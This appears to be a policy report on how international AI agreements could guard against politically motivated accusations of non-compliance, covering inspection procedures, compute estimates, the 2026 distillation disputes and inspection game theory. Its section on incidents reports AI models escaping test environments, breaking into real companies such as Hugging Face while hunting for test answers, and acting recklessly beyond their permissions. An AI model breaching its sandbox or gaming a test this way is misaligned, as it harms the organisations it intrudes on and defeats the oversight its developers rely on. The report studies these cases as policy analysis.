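# Safeguards against politically motivated accusations in international AI agreements

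## Accusations, errors and safeguards: the background

An accusation of non-compliance is a claim by one party to an international agreement that another has broken it. Arms control treaties commonly allow a state making such a claim to ask the other for an explanation, request an inspection, or bring the matter before the treaty's governing body. An agreement limiting the development or use of artificial intelligence would need a similar procedure, and it would have to work among governments that compete in the same industry and cannot see into each other's data centres. Some accusations would be right and some mistaken. Others might come from a government that mainly wanted a look inside a rival's laboratories or an excuse to leave the agreement. Safeguards against politically motivated accusations are rules that make such accusations less rewarding and less harmful. They are difficult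 to design because a rule that deters a dishonest accuser can also deter someone who has seen a real breach.

An accusation can have serious consequences before anyone has established whether it is true. At the least, the accused government has to answer questions. An inspection is a greater burden, since inspectors may see military or commercial secrets unrelated to the charge. A formal finding of violation can lead to sanctions. An accusation can also end an agreement. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the 1987 ban on a class of land-based missiles, in 2019, after accusing Russia for five years of breaking it. Russia denied the charge. An accusation can even lead to war. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding banned weapons, and a US-led coalition invaded the next month. The Iraq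 Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles.

### Four kinds of accusation

Accusations differ in whether the breach happened and in what the accuser believed. An accusation may be true, or it may be an honest mistake, as when the accuser misreads a satellite image. A government may also make an accusation without caring or checking whether it is true, because it wants what the accusation will bring. Finally, an accuser may know the charge is false, and may fabricate evidence for it.

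Accusations can also be pretextual, unfounded or both. An accusation is pretextual if a state makes it for some purpose other than establishing whether a violation occurred, whether or not the state believes it. An accusation is unfounded if the available evidence does not support it, which can happen through an honest mistake. A pretextual accusation may still have strong evidence behind it, and a state that does not care whether its accusation is true may happen to be right.

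Outsiders can often establish eventually whether a breach happened, but it is much harder to establish what the accuser believed. A US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been wrong in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons, which suggests a mistake. But the commission had no mandate to examine how policymakers had used those judgements, and people still dispute whether the administration was mistaken or indifferent to the truth. A procedure that had to settle that question before dealing with the charge would have been useless in 2003.

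A politically motivated accusation can still be true. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The administration objected to the treaty because it restricted the missile defences the administration wanted. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but in 1989 its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, conceded that it broke the treaty.

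Cases like this are likely to recur, because rivals have the strongest reason to watch each other and often the best means of doing it. A rule that rejected charges from hostile governments would therefore reject many true ones. The accuser's motive still affects how far to trust the evidence. It matters a great deal when a charge rests on the accuser's word about a secret source, but hardly at all when the evidence is a commercial satellite image that any other state can buy and examine.

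### False alarms and missed violations

Any procedure for judging accusations can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a signal or finding of violation when the accused has complied. A missed violation is a real breach that nobody detects or reports, or that the procedure fails to confirm. When the available evidence is fixed, a body can reduce one kind of error only by changing how much evidence it requires before it acts, which usually increases the other.

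Suppose, for illustration, that an agreement covers 1,000 data centres, of which 10 are breaking a rule, and a monitoring system scores each site on how suspicious its power use looks. With a fairly low cut-off for flagging sites, the system might catch 9 of the 10 violators but also flag 5% of the 990 compliant sites, which is about 50. About 85% of the flags would then be false alarms. Raising the cut-off until the system flags only 1% of compliant sites would reduce the false alarms to about 10, but the system might then catch only 6 violators, missing 4 instead of 1.

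Better evidence can reduce both false alarms and missed violations, but gathering it takes money and time and exposes secrets. When the evidence is fixed, the sensible cut-off for flagging a state depends on how much harm each error does, which depends on what follows a flag. Member states can tolerate many false alarms if a flag leads only to a polite question, but not if it leads straight to sanctions. This is the main reason for dividing a compliance case into stages and accepting weak evidence in the early ones.

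### The stages of a compliance case

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues define verification as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. They distinguish unilateral techniques, such as satellite imagery and intelligence operations, from cooperative ones, in which the state under scrutiny tries to show that it has complied. Arms control treaties call a state's own monitoring tools "national technical means", and suspicion often begins with what these tools detect. An on-site inspection is cooperative, and in a case of suspected violation it usually follows an exchange of questions.

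| Stage | What happens | Who usually handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | A satellite image, a sensor reading, an informant or a press story points to a breach | National intelligence agencies; the technical secretariat |
| Request for clarification | One state asks another for an explanation, directly or through the treaty organisation | The two governments; the executive council |
| Inspection | Inspectors visit a site, examine records and interview staff | The technical secretariat, after any vote that the treaty requires |
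| Report | Inspectors or experts set out what they found and how sure they are | The technical secretariat or an expert panel |
| Decision | Member states judge whether a breach occurred | The executive council or the full conference of members |
| Consequence | Loss of treaty rights, sanctions, referral to the Security Council, withdrawal, force | The conference, the Security Council or individual states |

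The technical secretariat is the treaty organisation's permanent staff, including its inspectors and analysts. The executive council is the elected body of member states that makes decisions between full conferences. Its members are governments with allies and trade interests, so even a careful technical report goes to politicians. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before either body may state a conclusion, and treaties often leave it vague.

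Council members may also vote on a requested inspection before it begins. Under a blocking vote, the inspection goes ahead unless a set majority stops it. Under an approving vote, it goes ahead only if a set majority agrees. The choice again trades one kind of error for another, since a blocking vote allows more inspections of innocent states and an approving vote leaves more breaches uninspected.

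Many agreements between two states have no such bodies. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In the bilateral treaties, the parties' own staff did the inspecting 95% of the time, an arrangement in which the accuser and the inspector are the same government. Under the INF Treaty, the United States kept thirty inspectors beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for bilateral ones.

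The stages do not always follow in order. A government can skip the clarification and go to the press, and a case may never start because no state wants to bring it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have historically not invoked challenge inspections, which one state demands of another at short notice, when the violator had a great power as its patron. For an AI treaty they therefore propose automatic triggers, so that an anomaly in the monitoring data could start an inspection without an accusation from any state. This would remove one ground for complaint, that the accuser was politically motivated, but sensors still produce false alarms, and governments would have to negotiate where to set the trigger.

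### Five safeguards

An independent technical panel is a group of specialists who take no instructions from the accuser or the accused. It examines the evidence at the inspection and report stages so that member states do not have to take either party's word. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. This is plausible, but their figures cover only the kinds of inspector that treaties use, not how accused governments received the findings.

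Corroboration is support from a second source that does not depend on the first. Two intelligence agencies that rely on the same informant therefore count as one source. A treaty can require corroboration before an inspection is opened, or later, before a finding of violation.

The right of reply allows the accused party to see the charge and the draft findings, and requires the organisation to consider and publish the party's answer. It applies from the request for clarification until the decision. A graded finding places a conclusion on a scale of confidence or seriousness, instead of limiting it to violation or no violation, so that inspectors can report that their evidence is suggestive but incomplete. Graded findings are used at the report stage and sometimes in the decision.

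Penalties for abuse apply to a government that makes an accusation in bad faith. It might have to pay for the inspection, for example, or temporarily lose the right to request another. The organisation would impose these penalties after the case ended, but their purpose is to deter bad-faith accusations before governments make them.

These rules differ in how they affect the two errors. A competent panel and a proper reply bring in new information, so they can reduce both false alarms and missed violations. A corroboration requirement reduces false alarms, but it also means missing any breach that only one source has seen, such as an engineer at the laboratory. Penalties can also lead to missed violations. They have to rest on a judgement about the accuser's state of mind, so a government with an honest but weak case may keep quiet if it fears that others will misjudge its motives.

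### International AI agreements as of December 2026

No agreement in force between states sets a binding limit on AI development. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) noted in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that many international initiatives up to then relied on voluntary commitments or broad principles. Proposals for a treaty limit on the computing power used to train a model remain drafts. The European Union's AI Act is binding and singles out general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps in a training run), but it regulates the companies that supply these models and does not limit what a state may build.

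The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a formal treaty. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but not national defence. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). According to Eunews, the convention enters into force about three months after the fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists no date of entry into force for it.

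The United States and China have reached some limited understandings on AI. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published before the two countries' leaders met in September 2026, described this as their only concrete understanding on AI to date. As the September summit closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had produced no formal AI agreement. The White House then issued a fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the fact sheet did not define an incident. The fact sheet also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".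 The Chinese state news agency's account, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), confirmed the dialogue and the channel but referred only to "artificial intelligence".

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the channel as a way for either side to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. It is not a procedure for accusations. As of mid-November, neither government had publicly said who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Washington does not want it to grow into much more. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported.

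On 20 November Bessent said that President Trump and Xi, meeting in Shenzhen, had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) relies on his description and cites no agreed text. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that a week later neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Bessent spoke of human involvement in any "major military operation". If one government accused the other of a breach, there would be no agreed definition of "major" or "involved" by which to judge the conduct.

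More states support negotiations on autonomous weapons. These talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in March that 128 states would discuss whether to agree on a non-binding text by consensus. By August, over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026). The experts adopted their final report on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. Their chair then presented it to the committee preparing the convention's Review Conference, due in November 2026. Stop Killer Robots regarded the conference as the moment to move from shared understandings to action.

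Accusations about weapons would also be especially hard to check. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and still only "limited" after five years of serious effort. They say rules on computation in data centres can't be verified today, because other states have no reliable knowledge of what a given data centre is computing, but they expect that five years of work on verification hardware and methods could make these rules verifiable.

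## Why AI activity is easy to misread or misrepresent

Governments can estimate how many AI chips a rival owns and where most of them are, but, as Harack and colleagues point out, they have no reliable way to see what the chips are doing. An accuser therefore starts from facts that others can confirm and adds assumptions about what a site is for and how heavily its chips are used. These assumptions may be honest mistakes, or the accuser may choose them deliberately to make a lawful site appear to breach the agreement.

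### What outsiders can see

Few companies make advanced AI chips, so sales and export records give a rough idea of who has bought them. Satellites show new buildings and cooling equipment, and a large site needs a grid connection that is hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining supply-chain tracking and power monitoring with intelligence work and whistleblowers to locate the world's AI chips. Together these sources can put an upper limit on how much computing a site could do, but they provide much less evidence of how much it actually did, or why.

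The same chips can train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers (parameters), or run a finished one to answer users' questions. A power load that follows the working day hints at a service with users but doesn't prove it. Scher and colleagues would begin chip monitoring by telling these two uses apart, but their inspectors would have access that outsiders lack. An electricity meter also records only a total, and a university cluster shared by a hundred research groups may draw as much power as a company training a single model. One large training run could also be mistaken for several smaller ones if, as Harack and colleagues assume, developers will be able to spread it over several data centres with little loss of efficiency.

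Outsiders can test a published model, and count its parameters if the developer releases them. However, a model's ability is a poor guide to how much computation was used to train it. Scher and colleagues note that better algorithms and data rapidly increase what developers can get from a training run of a given size. A surprisingly capable model may therefore come from an illegal training run or from clever engineering.

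Staff moves are even weaker evidence. A researcher who stops publishing may have joined a secret project or a company that guards its trade secrets. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, governments would restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence while people continued to use existing systems. The same specialists could work on the restricted research or on existing systems, and a method that makes a model cheaper to run may also make the next one cheaper to train.

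Inspectors also cannot tell from the chips whether a project belongs to the state. A private firm may work under a government contract, and officials may know about a project without having ordered it. A treaty can make this distinction less important by holding each government responsible for every company in its jurisdiction. Even then, accusing a government of ordering a breach is far more serious than accusing it of failing to notice one.

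### One site under a draft treaty

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes limits specific enough to test, though it presents the text as illustrative and the numbers as best guesses. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training (further training of an already trained model) above 10²³ FLOP. Before starting any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a government would have to give a new international agency the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. The run would be approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days, although the agency could give notice that it needed longer. Smaller runs would need no report. These limits are strict by recent standards. Scher and colleagues, who use the same 10²⁴ ceiling, estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

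Suppose a site has 1,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second, which is the draft's figure for Nvidia's H100. The site works for 17.5 days, or 1,512,000 seconds. At full speed it would perform

1,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 1,512,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. At 40% use, the total is about 0.6 × 10²⁴, which is below the ceiling. An accuser who assumes 100% use gets 1.5 × 10²⁴ and alleges a breach.

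The accuser's assumption is unrealistic. Meta reported using between 38% and 43% of its chips' peak speed when it trained its largest Llama 3 model, and Scher and colleagues assume 50% when they estimate the cost of training runs. This site would have to average about 67% of peak speed to reach the limit. But a spokesperson could still truthfully announce that the site "had the capacity" to exceed the limit in under three weeks, and leave the audience to conclude that it did.

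The accuser could also be right for a reason that has nothing to do with the 40%. Each of the following could keep the same 1,000 chips busy for the same 17.5 days:

| What the chips did | Operations | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Trained one new model, using 16-bit numbers | 0.6 × 10²⁴ | Legal if reported in advance and approved |
| Trained one new model at 40% of peak speed, using 8-bit numbers | About 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Illegal |
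| Gave an existing model further training | 0.6 × 10²⁴ | Illegal, at six times the post-training limit |
| Ran 100 separate research projects of equal size | 0.6 × 10²² each | Legal, with no report needed |
| Answered users' questions with an existing model | 0.6 × 10²⁴ | No training limit applies |

The 8-bit case arises because an H100 can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, which take up more memory. Under the draft, the count would be the 16-bit equivalent or the number of operations actually performed, whichever is higher.

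A few records would settle most of these questions. The advance report and its training code would show whether the project was new training and which number format the developer planned to use. The site's job logs would show whether the chips ran one project or a hundred, and the chips' performance counters would show how fast the chips ran.

An inspector could then check the total by a different route. For a standard language model, training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or piece of a word in the training data. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need

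6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³ = 0.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

If the saved model and the data records match those figures, the accuser's estimate is 2.5 times too high. Agreement between these records is not proof, because the operator supplies all of them, but an operator who wanted to understate the run would have to falsify them consistently. The records must already exist when the accusation is made, because the run may have ended months earlier and the chips keep no lasting trace of it.

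Under the draft, the agency would keep information about declared runs confidential unless it determined that a run broke the treaty. This protects commercial secrets, but a rival government watching a site could not find out whether the operator had reported a run there, and a cleared operator could not point to a published explanation.

### What measurement cannot settle

Better instruments can remove doubts about how many chips a site has, how heavily they were used and what format they used. They could probably also distinguish training a model from running one. For such checks, Harack and colleagues propose special hardware at each site and a separate data centre that both sides have verified and that could run confidential computations.

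The draft treaty's wording also leaves doubt about what counts as training. Engineers often repeat part of a calculation to save memory, which can raise the number of operations the chips perform by up to a third above the six-operations formula. The draft counts operations "done", which presumably includes the repeated work, but a developer who used the formula could honestly report 0.9 × 10²⁴ operations for a run that the chips' counters recorded as 1.2 × 10²⁴. The definition of a training run also includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches", in which engineers train many trial versions of a model to find good settings. The draft does not define "large-scale", which may determine whether fifty trials are one reportable run or fifty exempt ones. It is also unclear whether a developer must count the computing that another model used to write the training data.

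The draft agreement leaves many details to annexes, where a few worked examples would resolve most of the counting problems. Its broader terms will be harder to define. It defines dangerous AI activities partly as those that "substantially increase the risk" of superintelligence, and it would let the agency pause a run that shows "worrisome" capabilities. Two governments could have every log from a site and still disagree about whether either description applies.

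The draft's vague terms matter more because it also presumes intent. Development that exceeds the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A dispute over how to count repeated calculations could therefore end with a finding that a government was trying to build superintelligence, which the treaty exists to prevent.

### The distillation charges of 2026

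Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually a more capable one. No treaty covers it, but the American charges that Chinese companies distilled US models are probably the nearest thing so far to a compliance dispute over AI development. The two governments have argued about these charges without any agreed procedure.

Companies made the first accusations of 2026. In February, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April White House memo in which Kratsios, the science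 adviser, accused mostly China-based actors of copying American systems.

On 22 July Kratsios alleged that Moonshot, which had released its own Kimi K3 days earlier, had targeted Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Several AI researchers called the charge "political" or "reckless", objecting that Kratsios had offered no justification and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). A Moonshot employee pointed out that Fable 5 had become public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, and joked about having trained a frontier model in 15 days.

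The dates are good evidence that Moonshot did not build Kimi K3 mainly from Fable 5's answers. They don't rule out a short final round of training on those answers, and they don't bear on whether Moonshot used older American models. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made that broader allegation in September, saying that Moonshot had taken millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models starting in mid-2025, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

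China categorically rejected the American accusations in public. On 27 July, its commerce ministry said that they had no evidence or legal basis and applied a double standard (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It added that "as we understand it" many US companies had distilled Chinese models, but gave no evidence for this claim. After the September advisory, the foreign ministry told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States suppressed Chinese companies "under the pretext of countering distillation" (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

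The two sides were closer in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, US officials warned that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against theft, though they made no concrete commitments. Reuters reported this in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), for which it also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turning them into 10,750 examples for training one of Alibaba's models. Alibaba researchers also reported using GPT-4 to produce training material.

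It is hard to dispute that Chinese developers have trained models on the output of American models, because some of them published the fact. The evidence of fraud on a huge scale is harder to check because it comes largely from the American companies' own logs. Even with logs, separating unauthorised distillation from ordinary requests is difficult, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared it to looking for needles in a haystack (Michigan Public, 2026). Calling the practice theft adds a legal judgement. Distillation itself isn't illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. The agencies wrote only that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", and The Next Web rightly points out that this does not mean the government directed them. The Reuters review found that Chinese government documents encourage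 distillation but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

A politician can present all these claims as one, so that the strong evidence for the first seems to support the rest. The accused can likewise use the weakness of one claim about one model to dismiss them all.

The evidence here doesn't settle whether the American distillation charge was a pretext. Washington had obvious reasons to make the charge, since it supports the case for chip controls and casts doubt on cheap Chinese competitors. The timing is only weak evidence of a pretext. The April memo and the September advisory both came shortly before planned meetings between Trump and Xi, but with meetings planned for May, September and November, an accusation in most months of 2026 would have done so. The United States also held back from one obvious use of the charge. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet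 It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October it had put no Chinese model company on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, over distillation.

### AI models that entered real companies' systems

The other dispute that a hostile government could have exploited concerned accidents. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the answers to the test, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported. Anthropic then searched its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet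 access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

If one of those organisations had been a Chinese power company, the Chinese government could have accurately announced that an American company's AI, running without its usual safeguards, had broken into Chinese infrastructure. It could then have cited press reports from March that the Pentagon was discussing automated reconnaissance of China's power facilities with AI companies. It had already protested about this, according to China Daily (2026). It could easily have gone on to call the intrusion a rehearsal for war and the misconfiguration a cover story, since a government that had really ordered such an operation would also have an incentive to blame a faulty test.

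The actual Chinese coverage of the OpenAI case was milder. ChinaTalk found that the science ministry's newspaper gave a neutral, technical account and noted that no human had told the models to attack Hugging Face. State-led social media channels favored the line that OpenAI had lost control of its model. Some of the suspicion came from elsewhere. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) mentions a handful of cynics who accused OpenAI of inventing a scare story. But the victim, Hugging Face, was American, and a Chinese victim would have made the hostile version more useful to Beijing and more believable to the Chinese public.

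To rebut that version, Anthropic would have needed the instructions it gave the models, the settings of the test environment and the full transcripts. Anthropic or its testing partner held all of this evidence. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions, so they had made no reports of their own that could be compared with its account. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to transcripts and staff. METR is an American non-profit, so its review might satisfy American readers, but the Chinese government would probably want another evaluator involved.

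Similar cases can also make a true explanation look false. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. An accuser who merged this case with the one explained as a misconfiguration could say that a Western government had connected the model on purpose and that the misconfiguration explanation was a lie.

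Anthropic's own explanation changed within weeks. In July it judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' values. (A harness is the software around a model under test.) *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) withdrew that view. The misconfiguration was real, and Anthropic still believed proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. But it now concluded that the models had acted recklessly and dismissed strong evidence that the systems were real. It said that in July it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It also disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed.

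Anthropic probably revised its July account for the reason it gives, that it published early and then looked harder, but an opponent could present the revision as a confession that the first account was dishonest. A procedure that treated every changed account as evidence of guilt would encourage developers to say nothing until they were certain, which in this case would have kept the affected companies waiting. Closing the case on the July account would also have been a mistake, because it would have meant missing the fourth incident and accepting a diagnosis that Anthropic soon abandoned.

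## What inspection games say about false alarms and accusers

An agency that monitored data centres would have to decide how suspicious a reading must be before it raised an alarm, and the governments it watched would adapt to that decision. Game theorists have worked on this kind of problem since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the first serious studies. Their models, known as inspection games, show fairly clearly how many false alarms an inspector should accept. They are much less useful for understanding accusers, because nobody in the classic models gains from making an accusation. Later work by economists, mostly about whistleblowers and witnesses, partly addresses accusers' incentives.

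### The basic game

The mathematician Melvin Dresher set out the basic inspection game in 1962. An inspector has fewer visits than there are periods to cover, and the inspected party, which can count the visits, chooses when to break the rules. The smallest case has one visit and two months. A caught violation scores 1 for the inspector and −1 for the inspected party, an uncaught one scores the reverse, and no violation scores 0 for both. If the inspector always came in the same month, the inspected party could cheat safely in the other, so the inspector has to randomise. The general formulas in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) give a one-in-three chance of a first-month visit.

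The inspected party also violates in the first month with probability one in three. If it holds back and the inspector comes that month, it violates safely in the second. If it holds back and the inspector does not come, it complies in the second month, because the visit is then certain. Altogether it violates in five cases out of nine, and the inspector catches it in only one of the nine.

In 1966 Michael Maschler changed the game by letting the inspector announce and commit to the odds of a visit without revealing the date. At those odds the inspected party gains nothing by violating early, and von Stengel shows that it will act legally as long as the inspector has visits left. In the two-month case it then violates only after the inspector has used up the single visit, so violations occur in three cases out of nine instead of five. Maschler also dropped the assumption that one side's loss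 is the other's gain. This suits arms control better, since a detected breach leaves both the treaty organisation and the cheating state worse off than no breach would.

### How many false alarms to accept

In Dresher's model, an inspection always detects a violation in progress and never raises a false alarm. Real inspectors rely on measurements that can lead them to miss violations or raise false alarms. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of the field, treats inspection as a statistical test against an opponent who may tamper with the data.

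In the arms control model in *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004), a state gains G if it violates undetected and loses P if the inspector catches it. If false alarms never happened, the state would comply whenever a violation's chance of escaping detection was below P/(P + G). To deter the state, the inspector would have to detect more than half of all violations if G equaled P, and more than three quarters if G were three times P.

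This result no longer holds if inspections can produce false alarms. Suppose the inspected state loses F, which is less than P, from each false alarm, and the inspector loses something too. If the state were certain to comply, the inspector could only lose by checking, because every alarm would be false. But if the inspector stopped checking, the state would cheat, and checking would be worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, both sides randomise. The state's chance of violating rises with the false-alarm rate, because frequent false alarms make the inspector reluctant to check and the state takes advantage of this. Suppose the inspector detects 90% of violations and values catching one five times as much as avoiding a false alarm. Avenhaus's formula then gives a 2% chance of violation when 10% of checks on a compliant state produce false alarms, and a 6% chance when 30% do.

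The way out is again for the inspector to move first. In Avenhaus's second version the inspector always checks, chooses the false-alarm rate and announces it in a credible way. Write α for the false-alarm rate and β for the chance that a violation goes undetected. The state then has no reason to violate as long as

(P + G) × β + F × α ≤ P.

A stricter cut-off for raising alarms lowers α but raises β, so the inspector picks the lowest false-alarm rate that still satisfies the condition. That rate depends on the quality of the measurements. For illustration, suppose β = (1 − √α)², so that a 9% false-alarm rate gives about 51% detection. If the gain from cheating equals the penalty and a false alarm harms the state a fifth as much as the penalty, a 9% false-alarm rate is just enough to satisfy the condition. If the gain is three times the penalty, the inspector has to accept false alarms in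 26% of checks on compliant states to reach the 76% detection needed.

The term F × α represents the harm that false alarms do to a compliant state, which reduces what it gains by complying. If each false alarm did four fifths as much harm as the penalty, instead of one fifth, the inspector in the first example would need a 54% chance of detecting a violation, and so a false-alarm rate of about 10%. An agreement that lets member states treat an alarm as a finding therefore weakens deterrence as well as being unfair. A quick and cheap way to clear innocent states reduces the harm of a false alarm, which allows the inspector to raise fewer alarms.

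Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, note that various international safeguards systems notify the inspected party of the inspection procedure in advance. Their model covers monitoring over time, in which an early false alarm does more damage than a late one. The useful measure there is the average time to the first alarm, both when the state complies and when it cheats. A sensor with a 1% chance of a false alarm each day will produce its first one after about 100 days on average, and a treaty covering 1,000 sites with one such sensor each would have about ten false alarms a day.

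If announcing an inspection rule makes every state comply, every alarm the inspector raises is false. A government that wanted to discredit the inspectorate could then truthfully say that all its alarms had been mistaken. Deterrence still requires accepting these false alarms, because an inspector who responded by ignoring alarms would give states a reason to cheat.

### An inspector who wants an alarm

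In these models, the inspector always prefers that the inspected state comply, and loses something with each false alarm. This reasonably describes a technical secretariat that wants to keep its reputation, but not a rival government, which is usually who the inspectors work for under bilateral treaties.

Changing one sign in Avenhaus's model makes the inspector gain from a false alarm instead of losing. Its best policy is then to set the false-alarm rate at 100% and accuse everyone. The inspected state still complies, but only because the model assumes that a false alarm harms it less than a true one, which requires someone to eventually establish which alarms were false. If nobody did, a compliant state would suffer the same penalty as a cheat and would have no reason to comply. An independent panel that reviews the evidence after an alarm is therefore more important when the inspector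 is biased, because only the panel can then distinguish compliant states from cheats.

Recent models of AI agreements mostly concern cheating and leave out dishonest accusers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares types of agreement by how much defecting first would improve a state's chance of winning the AI race. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models ways a state could show restraint and avert a preventive attack when others genuinely fear that it plans to dominate them with AI.

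*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents the most detailed of these models, which examines when the United States and China, or any two similar rivals, could sustain a pause in frontier development. In the worked example, each country gets 2.5 from a pause that both respect, before subtracting the cost of monitoring, and 1.0 from an open race. A country that secretly advances and succeeds gets 3.2. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both return to the race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of exposure reaches 32%, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. This threshold is encouragingly low, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times out of three.

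Gan assumes that every finding is truthful. If some findings can be false and the payoffs stay the same, the required chance of exposing a cheat rises. If there is a 10% chance that a false finding will end a pause that both countries are respecting, complying is worth 2.35 instead of 2.5, and the required chance of exposure is 39%. With a 30% chance of a false finding, it is 52%.

A false charge could also be a way of cheating. If a government accused its rival, restarted its own research in supposed self-defence and got a head start while the rival kept to the pause, its payoff would be 3.2, the model's value for a successful secret advance. The payoffs also suggest that the temptation to leave on a pretext would grow as the pause went on. Chips keep improving and multiplying during a pause, so a secret project launched later needs less time to catch up, and deterring it takes more monitoring.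 After the cost of monitoring, the pause in Gan's example is worth 1.64 to each country at the start, 1.04 at month 18 and 0.70 at month 24, when an open race would be worth 1.0. Gan's governments decline to continue at that point, but a real government might prefer to blame the other side for ending the pause.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) disputes the idea that states would cheat whenever they could. It describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint as long as it is confident enough that the other is holding back. States never need to be certain of this, so verification does not have to be perfect. That makes missed violations seem less worrying but false accusations more dangerous, because an accusation that lowers confidence far enough could restart the race between two states that had both complied.

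### What one alarm is worth

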